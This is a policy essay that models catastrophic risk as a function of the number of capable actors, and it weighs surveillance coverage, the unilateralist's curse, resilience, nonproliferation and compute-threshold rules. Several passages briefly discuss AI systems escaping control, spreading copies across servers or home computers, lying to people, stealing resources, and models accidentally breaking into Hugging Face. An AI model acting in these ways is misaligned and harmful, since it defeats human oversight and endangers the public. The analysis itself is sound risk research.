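### The chance that at least one acts

Suppose there are *N* capable actors, and each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that a particular actor does not cause one is 1 − *p*. If the actors are independent of each other, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance *P* that at least one does is therefore

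*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When *pN* is well below 1, *P* is approximately *pN*, so ten times as many actors means ten times the risk. Sotos applies the same formula over many years and finds that the chance of a catastrophe reaches one half after about 0.7 ÷ (*pN*) years. The table gives both results for a *p* of one in a million.

| Capable actors (*N*) | Who might be that numerous | Chance in one year | Time until the chance reaches one half |
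|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The leading developers | 0.001% | 69,000 years |
| 10,000 | Biologists with the skill and a laboratory | 1% | 69 years |
| 10 million | People who can run a strong model | 99.995% | 25 days |

The number of actors may grow. If 1,000 people are capable this year and cheaper models double that number annually, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 64 percent, compared with 1 percent if the number stays at 1,000.

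Sotos considers a future in which hospitals employ a million people who engineer viruses to treat cancer. To keep the risk of civilization ending within ten years down to 1 percent, each of them would need a yearly *p* below one in a billion. He calls this "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". But he chose his values of *p* without measuring them, and he assumes that a weapon always works once someone uses it. His results show how much the risk depends on *N*, but they can't reliably predict how long civilization will last.

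### Who would want to

Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy civilization. This figure is a judgment rather than a count. It is also not a yearly rate, because a willing person might never try, or might try and fail.

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone on Earth had one. If the button caused human extinction, the person pressing it would have to want everyone to die, including themselves. That rules out nearly all states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it. Some religious groups have wanted to destroy the world, and others have committed mass suicide, as 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult did in 1997. Torres knew of no notable group that had both aims. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, expected its own followers to survive the war it hoped to start.

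Torres thinks the most numerous candidates are individuals with private grievances. The two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 killed 13 people. They had also placed propane bombs that could have killed all 488 people in the cafeteria, but the bombs failed. Torres thinks the two students would have pressed a doomsday button.

That may be true, but far more people may be willing to press a button, which takes a moment, than to spend months carefully making a virus. AI would increase *p* as well as *N* if it made the work quick and easy enough for someone to finish while still angry.

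Most of the catastrophes a defense regime has to prevent would fall well short of extinction. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres 2023) distinguishes extinction from three other aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, and setting off a global war. Someone with one of those three aims may expect to survive, so more people probably hold them than want everyone dead.

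One case allows a very crude estimate of *p* for trained biologists. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefense researcher mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Suppose that about 180,000 people have had comparable skills at any given time since then, and that only this researcher used them in an attack. That makes one attack in 4.5 million person-years, or a *p* of about two in ten million. With only one case, the true rate could be much higher or lower. The rate for attempts at mass death is presumably lower, since the letters included an instruction to take penicillin.

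### Where the formula goes wrong

Uncertainty about *p* can greatly lower the estimated chance of a catastrophe when many actors are capable of causing one. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that *p* is practically zero, because people who can do the work almost never want to kill at random, and a 10 percent chance that it is one in 100,000. The average is still one in a million. But with 10 million capable actors, the chance of a catastrophe this year is about 10 percent, rather than the 99.995 percent it would be if *p* were known to be one in a million, because there is a 90 percent chance that nobody will act, however many people could. With 10,000 actors, the chance stays near 1 percent.

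The near-certainty in the last row of the table therefore requires confidence that *p* isn't much lower than one in a million. Sotos remarks that letting *p* vary around an average would only shorten a civilization's expected survival. That is true if *p* differs from actor to actor, but uncertainty about a *p* that all actors share would lengthen expected survival.

Actors also influence each other. According to Torres, the Columbine attackers wanted their attack to be as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing four years earlier. If attacks inspire imitators, they come in clusters, with several in some years and none in more years than the formula predicts.

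People with the ability to do harm may be less likely to want to. Becoming a biologist takes years of study and supervised work, during which many people with violent plans would drop out or attract attention. If this makes biologists a tenth as likely to attack as other people, the yearly risk from 10,000 of them falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Training is far from a perfect filter, as the anthrax letters showed. Torres also notes that members of the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental group, are mostly well-educated men who are good with technology. A model that replaced some of the training would weaken the filter further, because people who could never have finished a degree would gain the ability too. The average *p* would then rise along with *N*.

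In the formula, an actor who fails can try again the next year, but a real failure may injure the attacker, use up materials that are hard to replace, or bring in the police. If the police stop nine in ten attackers before they do any harm, *p* is a tenth of what it would otherwise be. How much this helps depends on whether anyone investigates. Aum Shinrikyo carried on for years after its first failures. Good advice from a model could also reduce the number of failures for the police to notice.

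On balance, these objections lower the estimates for large *N*, but the number of actors still matters. A tenfold increase in *N* can cancel out a tenfold reduction in *p* from better policing, and *N* has been growing quickly.

### Developers who mean no harm

Torres expects that many more people could cause a disaster by accident than would cause one on purpose. Sotos cites an accident in biology, in which a flu virus that scientists had preserved in a laboratory caused a pandemic in the late 1970s.

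For accidents, *p* can be much higher than one in a million, so even a small *N* makes them a serious danger. If each of ten developers has a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent. It would take 100,000 malicious people with a *p* of one in a million to create the same risk. The 1 percent is an illustration, but smaller accidents happen at about that rate or higher. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face by accident, and one such incident in a year among a few dozen developers is a rate of a few percent per developer.

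The number of developers matters even if each one thinks carefully before acting. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each of them can take some action that affects the whole group, and each relies on their own judgment of whether it would do good. The paper shows that someone will then take the action more often than is best. The cautious members can't prevent it, so the most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone.

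Suppose, for example, that publishing a certain model's weights would do harm, and that the harm has a size of 1 on some scale. Several developers have built equivalent models. Each estimates the value of publishing, with random errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if the estimate comes out above zero. A single developer makes this mistake 16 percent of the time. With more developers, the chance that at least one publishes rises quickly:

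| Developers | Chance that someone publishes if the harm is 1 | Chance that someone publishes if the harm is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 30 | 99% | 50% |

Although these developers are all equally reckless, the group becomes more reckless as it grows because it is more likely to include someone with a large error. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar effect at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

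Real developers also profit from what they publish or sell. If profit led each of the ten to go ahead whenever it estimated the harm at less than 0.5, the chance of a harmful release would rise from 82 to 98 percent.

Developers could correct for the curse by requiring stronger evidence before they publish. If each of the ten published only when its estimate was above 1.1, the chance of the harmful release would fall back to about 16 percent. A good model, with a true value of +1, would still almost certainly be released, because only one of the ten needs to estimate its value above 1.1. Another remedy, mentioned on the discussion site EA Forum, is for the group to decide together. Both remedies require developers to accept a limit that a competitor might ignore.

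*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support a general rule against acting alone, and adds that Bostrom and colleagues admit this. Many useful inventions would never have appeared if their inventors had needed everyone's consent. The objection is weaker for irreversible actions, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. A better reason to doubt the figures in the table is that developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors are not independent. If all ten made exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful release would be 16 percent, the same as for one developer.

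GLM-5.3 is a real example of one developer deciding for everyone. Once Z.ai had published it, OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer keep the ability from the public by being cautious.

### Malicious people or careless developers

The danger from biological weapons depends mainly on the number of malicious people who have the skill and a laboratory. At the crude rate of two in ten million, the chance of an attack by one of 10,000 capable biologists would be 0.2 percent a year, or about 2 percent in a decade. Premise 4 is weak with so few actors. If better models and automated laboratories let a million people do the same work, the chance would be 18 percent a year, even if the newcomers were no more malicious than the biologists.

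The danger from hacking also depends on the number of malicious people, but criminals and spies already attack networks every day, so the expected number of serious attacks, *pN*, is a more useful measure than the chance of at least one attack. If a million people could run a serious attack and one in 10,000 of them tried each year, defenders would face 100 attacks a year. They might cope if the attacks were spread out, but perhaps not if ten came in the same week.

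The risk of losing control of an AI system comes mostly from careless developers, at least while only a few dozen organizations can train the most capable models. One more developer with poor safety practices could add more risk than thousands of additional users. This would change if a published model could survive and spread on its own, because anyone who downloaded it could then deliberately let it spread.

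Careless developers can also increase the danger from malicious people. If a careless developer publishes a model that can guide a novice through an attack, everyone who can run the model gets that help, and people who lacked only that help become capable actors the same day.

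## How much coverage a given number of actors requires

A government that faces ten capable companies can monitor all ten. If ten million people are capable, it will miss some of them, and premise 5 depends on how many it can afford to miss. As before, let *N* be the number of capable actors and *p* the chance that each one causes a catastrophe in a given year. Suppose a regime covers a share *c* of them and stops every covered actor who tries. The actors it misses then cause (1 − *c*)*Np* catastrophes a year on average. To keep that average at or below a target *e*, the regime needs

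*c* ≥ 1 − *e* / (*Np*)

In the table, *p* is one in a million and *e* is one in a thousand, or one catastrophe per thousand years. The last column shows what happens if better defenses make each actor a tenth as likely to succeed.

| Capable actors (*N*) | Coverage needed | Coverage needed if defenses cut *p* tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | None |
| 10,000 | 90% | None |
| 100,000 | 99% | 90% |
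| 1 million | 99.9% | 99% |
| 10 million | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The regime can leave out at most *e*/*p* actors, however large *N* is. In the middle column, that limit is 1,000. Leaving out no more than 1,000 people is easy when 2,000 are capable and very hard when ten million are. Cutting *p* tenfold raises the limit to 10,000. If 10,000 people are capable, the regime then needs no coverage, but if ten million are, it still has to cover 9.99 million of them, down from 9.999 million. Defenses would have to cut *p* by a factor of 10,000 to make coverage unnecessary for ten million capable actors.

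These figures understate the coverage required, because they assume that the regime stops every attacker it covers. If it fails to stop one in a hundred of them, even covering everyone is not enough once *N* passes 100,000. Attackers also have more reason than other people to avoid coverage. If the people who avoid it are ten times as likely to attack as the average person, the allowance falls from 1,000 to 100.

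A regime may have to cover almost everyone even if *p* is probably close to zero. Suppose again that there is a 90 percent chance that *p* is practically zero and a 10 percent chance that it is one in 100,000. This doubt greatly lowers the chance of a catastrophe among ten million unmonitored people. But to reduce the yearly chance to one in a thousand, the regime could still leave out only about 1,000 people, because it has to plan for the case where the danger is real.

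A regime that must cover a high percentage of actors may still target a few developers rather than watch the public. If each of ten developers has a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model, the formula gives a required coverage of 99 percent, which means covering all ten. The hard part is making the rules effective, since they would have to cut each developer's annual risk from 1 percent to 0.01 percent.

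### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's argument for near-universal coverage starts with the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard thought of in 1933. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what people could have done if glass, metal and a battery had been enough to make one.

In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard could have tried to keep the idea secret, but to persuade other physicists to keep quiet he would have had to tell them why. The United States could have banned nuclear physics, but students forced out of the field would have speculated about the reason until some worked it out, and scientists in other countries would have discovered the idea independently. After the first explosions, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden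 theirs. Bostrom expects that even in the optimistic version many cities would have been lost, and the survivors would have lived with informants, police raids and constant monitoring.

Bostrom generalizes this into the vulnerable world hypothesis, which says that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features: states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from preparing illegal acts, countries cannot reliably solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 percent lasting over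 a decade.

There are then four possible solutions, and he thinks two of them can help only a little. Ending technological progress is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he favors slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective research. Changing people's motives would achieve surprisingly little. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would cut this kind of risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so devastation might take many attackers or only one. Halving the number of willing attackers matters only in a narrow part of that range.

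That leaves policing good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an attack, and global governance strong enough to make every country provide that policing. The formula shows why Bostrom wants both. If a country with 1 percent of the world's ten million capable actors refused to monitor them, 100,000 people would be outside the regime, a hundred times the allowance.

False alarms are a further problem. Ten million capable people, each with a *p* of one in a million, would include about ten attackers a year. A system that wrongly accused one innocent person in a thousand each year would accuse about 10,000 people, or 1,000 for every attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. The system's ratio of false accusations to attackers would be ten times higher than that.

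He also doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious, because a surveillance system of this kind would take many years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He considers having governments build it early and keep it on standby, but admits this would make oppression more likely. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labor of mass surveillance, so the system becomes easier to afford and also easier to abuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that AI monitors could protect privacy if their operators wiped the monitors' memories. That would limit what officials could learn, provided people could trust them to do the wiping.

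In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

### Whether good AIs could stop bad ones

Byrnes argued in 2022 that relying on well-behaved AI systems for defense, instead of watching everyone who might build a dangerous one, would fail in many situations, even if the good systems were very powerful. Attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust a good system enough to let it act, and it may not get the resources it needs.

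The commenter Max Ra quotes a passage from another of Byrnes's posts that explains the imbalance. An AI outside human control can steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics or blackouts. It can also act without first getting many people to agree.

Byrnes does not expect better cybersecurity, international coordination or more resilient societies to close this gap. He sees three drastic alternatives: forcibly preventing anyone from building artificial general intelligence, building a friendly system that people cannot correct or switch off and letting it defend the world, or mounting a huge defensive effort after an AI catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these, partly because mistakes could themselves be disastrous.

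*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* reaches a similar conclusion. Its hoped-for outcome is that whoever first controls such a system would declare a worldwide moratorium on further development, offer to share the benefits, and use their AI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Coverage would then be nearly universal. The post leaves open how likely leaders are to behave this sensibly.

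Byrnes's argument is strongest where a bad AI needs few resources to do irreversible harm, for example by spreading a pathogen. It is weaker if the AI first needs to run many copies of itself, because a defender with a large data center could run far more copies of its own AI. The bad AI would probably also start later than the defender's, unless the leading developers built it themselves.

### Hardening targets, guarding chokepoints and accepting small disasters

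Defenders could avoid having to watch everyone by making attacks fail no matter who attempts them. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a well-known scenario in which AI kills everyone, and points out that the same scenario implies cures for cancer and even aging by 2029. People in that world would have far better defenses than today's, so countermeasures that look unrealistic now should be judged against what both sides could do by then. This is a fair point about technology, but defenders would still have to install the defenses everywhere in time.

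Hardening also has to work against every serious kind of attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes this a condition for relying on defensive technology once terrorists have advanced AI, since threats of retaliation would not deter an attacker who expects to die. If hacking and biological weapons each contribute half of *p*, perfect computer security halves *p*. The gain could be smaller, because some of the hackers might switch to biological weapons.

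Several imperfect defenses can together stop nearly all attackers. If four defenses each stop nine attackers in ten, and their failures are independent, only one attacker in 10,000 gets through. With ten million capable actors, that rate would be just low enough to make coverage unnecessary in the example above. In practice the failures will not be fully independent, because someone skilled enough to get past one defense is more likely to get past the next.

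A regime that guards a chokepoint can monitor a short list of firms instead of a huge number of people, but it needs to cover almost the whole list. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. When he wrote it, no US federal rule required providers to screen their orders. Even if 37 of the 38 refused, an attacker could keep trying until one accepted, although each refusal would give someone a chance to alert the police. Inspecting 38 firms is much easier than inspecting every biologist, and it doesn't require knowing who the attacker is.

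A society can also decide to live with some attacks. Bostrom compares two cases in which a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to succeed. In one, the team makes a single bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive, and he is not sure this world would count as vulnerable. In the other, the team makes a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release, and he expects civilization to be destroyed within a few years. Both cases have the same number of capable teams and the same difficulty, so the required coverage differs only because people can tolerate a much larger *e* in the nuclear case.

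For hacking, a tolerable *e* may be well above one. If attackers would make 100 serious attacks a year and a country could recover from 20, the regime would need to stop 80 percent of them. Ordinary police work and better security might achieve that. But the total still matters even when no single attacker could destroy civilization, as in the world of glass-and-battery bombs, where hundreds of people could each destroy a city.

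### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to rely mainly on resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they define this as preparing for shocks, such as a leak of model weights, so that they are less likely to cause harm and the harm is less severe. They reject nonproliferation, or limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They argue that such limits need "increasingly draconian measures" to remain effective as training gets cheaper, that a single leak can undo them, and that they draw attention away from the places where attacks would do damage.

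Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that nonproliferation may provide only months of delay. It answers Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By their account, Thompson thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities make it unlike earlier technologies and justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure extraordinary if it acts on harm that nobody has yet shown, restricts people who would not be responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic processes. Near-universal surveillance would certainly meet the second criterion and quite possibly all three, so by their standard it would need an exceptionally strong justification.

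Narayanan and Kapoor draw their main evidence from software. For years, automated tools have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used the same tools, with better access to their own systems, and security improved. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the adjustment to internet attacks was not painless. For a short time attackers had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies could be similarly vulnerable now.

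Resilience is also harder to put into practice, because it requires legislators, agencies, utilities and many others to act, while a government can restrict a few AI companies by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the slow progress so far on the weakness of ordinary policymaking in the United States. They also acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* raises the same concern. It predicts that AI will start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, which would leave institutions far less time to adapt than Narayanan and Kapoor assume.

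Amodei's objection is harder to answer, because it does not depend on fast progress. Even if the wish to kill as many people as possible is extremely rare, he writes, "it only has to materialize once". He expects only limited help from biological defenses and worries that AI will give a violent loner the skills of a trained virologist. He would still bet that an attack won't come immediately after it becomes widely possible. Most such people may lack the patience for months of work, and they may not want to use a disease that might infect them too. But he doesn't want to depend on that among millions of people over several years.

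Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment work whether or not an attacker used AI. That is true, and the laboratory trial with novices suggests that the practical steps still matter. But these restrictions are chokepoints, and the MIT study found the one it tested almost completely unguarded. For biology, the case for resilience depends on governments taking measures they have been slow to take.

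### The case for keeping AI from rogue actors

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) favor nonproliferation because they think attackers have the advantage in the worst cases. Operators of power grids and water systems often leave software unpatched for years or even decades, sometimes because they cannot stop the system to install a fix and sometimes because the company that wrote the software has gone out of business. A pathogen can spread before anyone has a treatment. Hendrycks and colleagues accept wide sharing of technologies that favor defenders, but want limits on those that favor attackers and could cause catastrophic harm.

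Their measures are meant to keep *N* small, at least among terrorists and small hostile states. A seller of advanced AI chips would need a license naming the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the records put them. New software on the chips could report their location and shut them down if their authorization was not regularly renewed. AI companies would protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, filter dangerous requests, and check the identity of customers who want sensitive help. Hendrycks and colleagues do not think companies can realistically keep weights from the most capable spy agencies. They propose that great powers restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects.

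They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist. Some published models may already be that good, since general capability scores suggest that open-weight models matched o3's expert-level virology skill by early 2026. An agreement signed now could stop better models from spreading but could not recall the ones already published.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise the best objection, which is about falling costs. Tracking chips is much like tracking uranium only while a dangerous system needs many advanced chips. Chip tracking would miss a model that fits on one gaming card, and Z.ai showed with GLM-5.3 how much post-training can add to a base model that people already have. The whole plan therefore depends crucially on how long compute thresholds and release rules could hold *N* down.

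Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this. They call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" to malicious use and want policymakers to use the time it gives them to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. The two sides disagree more about open models and concentrated power than about whether hospitals need better security. A modest delay and a large investment in defense would give both sides much of what they want, but a delay without the investment would mostly postpone the problem.

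### When nearly everyone has to be covered

A regime facing many capable actors has to find almost all of them only if one successful attack would be catastrophic and attackers no longer share a chokepoint. If a society can recover from one successful attack, it can accept a higher *e* and leave more people alone. If attackers still depend on a few suppliers, the regime can cover those suppliers instead.

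Biological weapons meet the condition about catastrophic harm, since one release could start a pandemic. They do not yet meet the condition about chokepoints, because most attackers would still need made-to-order DNA, regulated materials or a laboratory. Cheap machines that let people make DNA themselves and automated laboratories could together remove much of that dependence, even without further progress in AI.

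By contrast, someone with GLM-5.3 and an ordinary budget can hack without a special supplier, but the victims of the known attacks in 2026 could survive the damage. That could change if one attacker could do lasting physical harm in many places at once. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack in which hacked thermostats switch on and off together until the power surges burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Stocking spare transformers and building thermostats that ignore such commands would protect the grid from that attack without anyone having to monitor computer owners.

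An escaped AI might need to succeed only once. As long as a dangerous population of copies needs hundreds of servers, data center owners and cloud companies could notice and switch off much of it. They could do much less against a system that could cause the same harm from a few thousand home computers.

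## How long rules based on training compute stay effective

While the most dangerous models still take a data center to train, a government only has to cover a few developers. Lawmakers usually identify them by training compute, exempting developers whose models take fewer than a set number of operations to train.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", so the developer has to assess the model's dangers, report serious incidents and protect the weights. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. According to the California Department of Technology, that total includes the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply only to developers above the threshold that had more than $500 million in revenue the year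 before. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), these companies must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. They generally have 15 days to report an incident that caused harm, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

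Training compute is a convenient criterion because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But the number of operations needed for a given ability keeps falling, so the models that can be trained below a fixed threshold become more capable every year.

### A year on one gaming card

In the extreme case, someone could train a dangerous model at home. A top gaming card performs about 200 trillion operations per second at full speed. If it runs for a year (31.5 million seconds) and achieves 40 percent of that speed, it performs

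2 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is 4,000 times less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of *a* each year, the card can train a model as good as today's 10²⁵-FLOP models after log 4,000 ÷ log *a* years. This is about 7.5, 4.6 or 2 years for the low, middle and high estimates of *a*, which are 3, 6 and 60. If the owner also upgrades to a newer card, and cards get 1.4 times as fast each year, the wait is 5.8, 3.9 or 1.9 years.

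These figures count only arithmetic, and a home developer would face other limits. Training takes much more memory than running a model, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter, so a 32 GB card has room to train only about 2 billion parameters. The leading open-weight models have hundreds of times as many. Slower memory can hold the rest, but then the card sits idle much of the time. The developer also needs good training data and the skill to use it. The gains may also be smaller at this scale, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important inventions helped large training runs far more than small ones. These limits make 7.5 years more believable than 2 for a model trained from scratch on one card.

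A group with a hundred cards would get there 4.2 years sooner at the slowest rate, after a little over three years. The calculation also assumes that the group starts from scratch, but it could start from a published model and add only the missing ability.

### Leading models below the line

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations already misses some of the best models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He says public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. He attributes most of the recent growth in abilities to better algorithms, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

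backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that the figure includes post-training. A reply points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have taken more than 10²⁶.

SB 53 covers Anthropic if even one of its models was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, because the law then counts the company as a frontier developer. But a competitor that trained an equally good model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and never used more compute on any other model, would have no duties under the law. Compute was already only a rough guide to danger, since a competitor had matched Grok 3 with much less of it. Kaplan's figures show that this problem is now common among the models the law is meant to cover. They also cast doubt on forecasts of how many models will pass 10²⁶ FLOP, because those forecasts depend partly on outside estimates of compute.

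backslashN calls the news "really bad" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and suspects that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to be dangerous. That seems premature. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so reaching 10²⁶ in a year at 40 percent of full speed takes about 8,000 of them. At roughly $31,000 each, they cost $250 million, and a purchase of that size is hard to hide. After two years of threefold gains, however, about 900 chips would be enough, and after two years of sixfold gains, about 220, which would cost $7 million.

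### Lowering the line every year

A regulator could keep covering models of the same ability by lowering the compute threshold as fast as training methods improve. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to 10²³ within 4.2 years if methods improve threefold each year, within 2.6 years if they improve sixfold, and within about 1.1 years if they improve sixtyfold.

The list of covered developers would soon grow long. By Epoch AI's 2025 counts, about ten times as many models had passed 10²³ FLOP as had passed 10²⁵, and many more developers will be able to afford 10²³ by the time the threshold falls to that level. Some of them could hardly pay for the safeguards. OpenAI said that stronger security for its own training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and an executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed doubted that smaller competitors could absorb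 such costs.

California's procedure for changing the threshold is also slow. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Lawmakers replaced that power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes. The first report is due by January 1, 2027.

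The report is also unlikely to recommend lowering the compute threshold as fast as costs fall, because the department has to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the largest training runs keep growing, that could mean raising the threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains the review as a protection against the law gradually covering more developers as compute gets cheaper. Focusing on the frontier makes sense for a law about new abilities, which usually appear first in the leading models, but it does not help against an old ability that has become cheap. In their findings, included in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislators accept that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks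 and require another law.

In November 2026, a state report went further and recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers could not avoid such standards by staying below a compute threshold, but the state would have to inspect every developer, however small.

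### Counting money or testing ability

Some proposals set their thresholds in dollars instead of operations. A Michigan bill described in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Such a rule would keep covering the leading companies even if their methods became much more efficient, because they would presumably keep spending. It would not cover a start-up that spent $50 million in total, regardless of what it built.

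Training cost is an even worse measure than compute for tracking the spread of one ability, because chips get cheaper too. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost less than $5 million after 2.1 years if methods improve threefold a year, 1.4 years if they improve sixfold, and about eight months if they improve sixtyfold.

A rule could instead apply to any model that performs well enough on tests of dangerous abilities. Three federal proposals before Congress in December 2026 move toward this approach. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would have a new Commerce Department regulator set up tests for advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released.

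Tests measure the danger itself, so falling costs do not make them obsolete. But the regulator still has to decide whom to test, and if it uses a compute threshold for that, falling costs will make the threshold obsolete. Tests also come late, because a developer has to train a model at least partly before anyone can test it, and by then a thief can steal the weights. A passing score can also go out of date if later post-training makes the model much better at hacking, as it did with GLM-5.3.

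Companies could also use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that each company commit to limits based partly on loss, and not cross a limit until it is better at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss improves whether a developer uses more compute or better methods, so a limit on it would not weaken as methods improve. Kaplan is interested in shared measures of this kind but thinks loss has drawbacks as a limit. It does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, so it would not have shown GLM-5.3's improvement. Pachocki's limits are also voluntary, so a careless developer need not adopt them.

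### MIRI's draft agreement

A government could also try to stop the required compute from falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, includes this in a draft treaty. They mainly want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely. They think this could take decades.

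The United States and China would lead the agreement, which has four main limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP requires approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that makes general AI models more capable or that would help people get around the agreement.

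Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The agreement would therefore have banned both, although both fall below the EU's threshold. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

The chip limit fits the ban on large training runs well at first. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of full speed perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Their owner could secretly pass 10²² FLOP in under three weeks but would need five years to reach 10²⁴. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, however, then after 1.5 years the same chips could match a current 10²⁴-FLOP model with one year of training. With sixfold gains a year, they could do so after 11 months of progress.

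This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Using the estimate of threefold gains, they warn that "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". They are not sure anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Restricting research would keep the regime targeted, since by their estimate only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do that research. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs use only known methods.

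If the restrictions cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.3-fold, the gaming card would take about 32 years, instead of 7.5, to match today's 10²⁵-FLOP models. But most of that benefit depends on chips not getting faster. If gaming cards kept getting 1.4 times faster each year, the wait would be 14 years.

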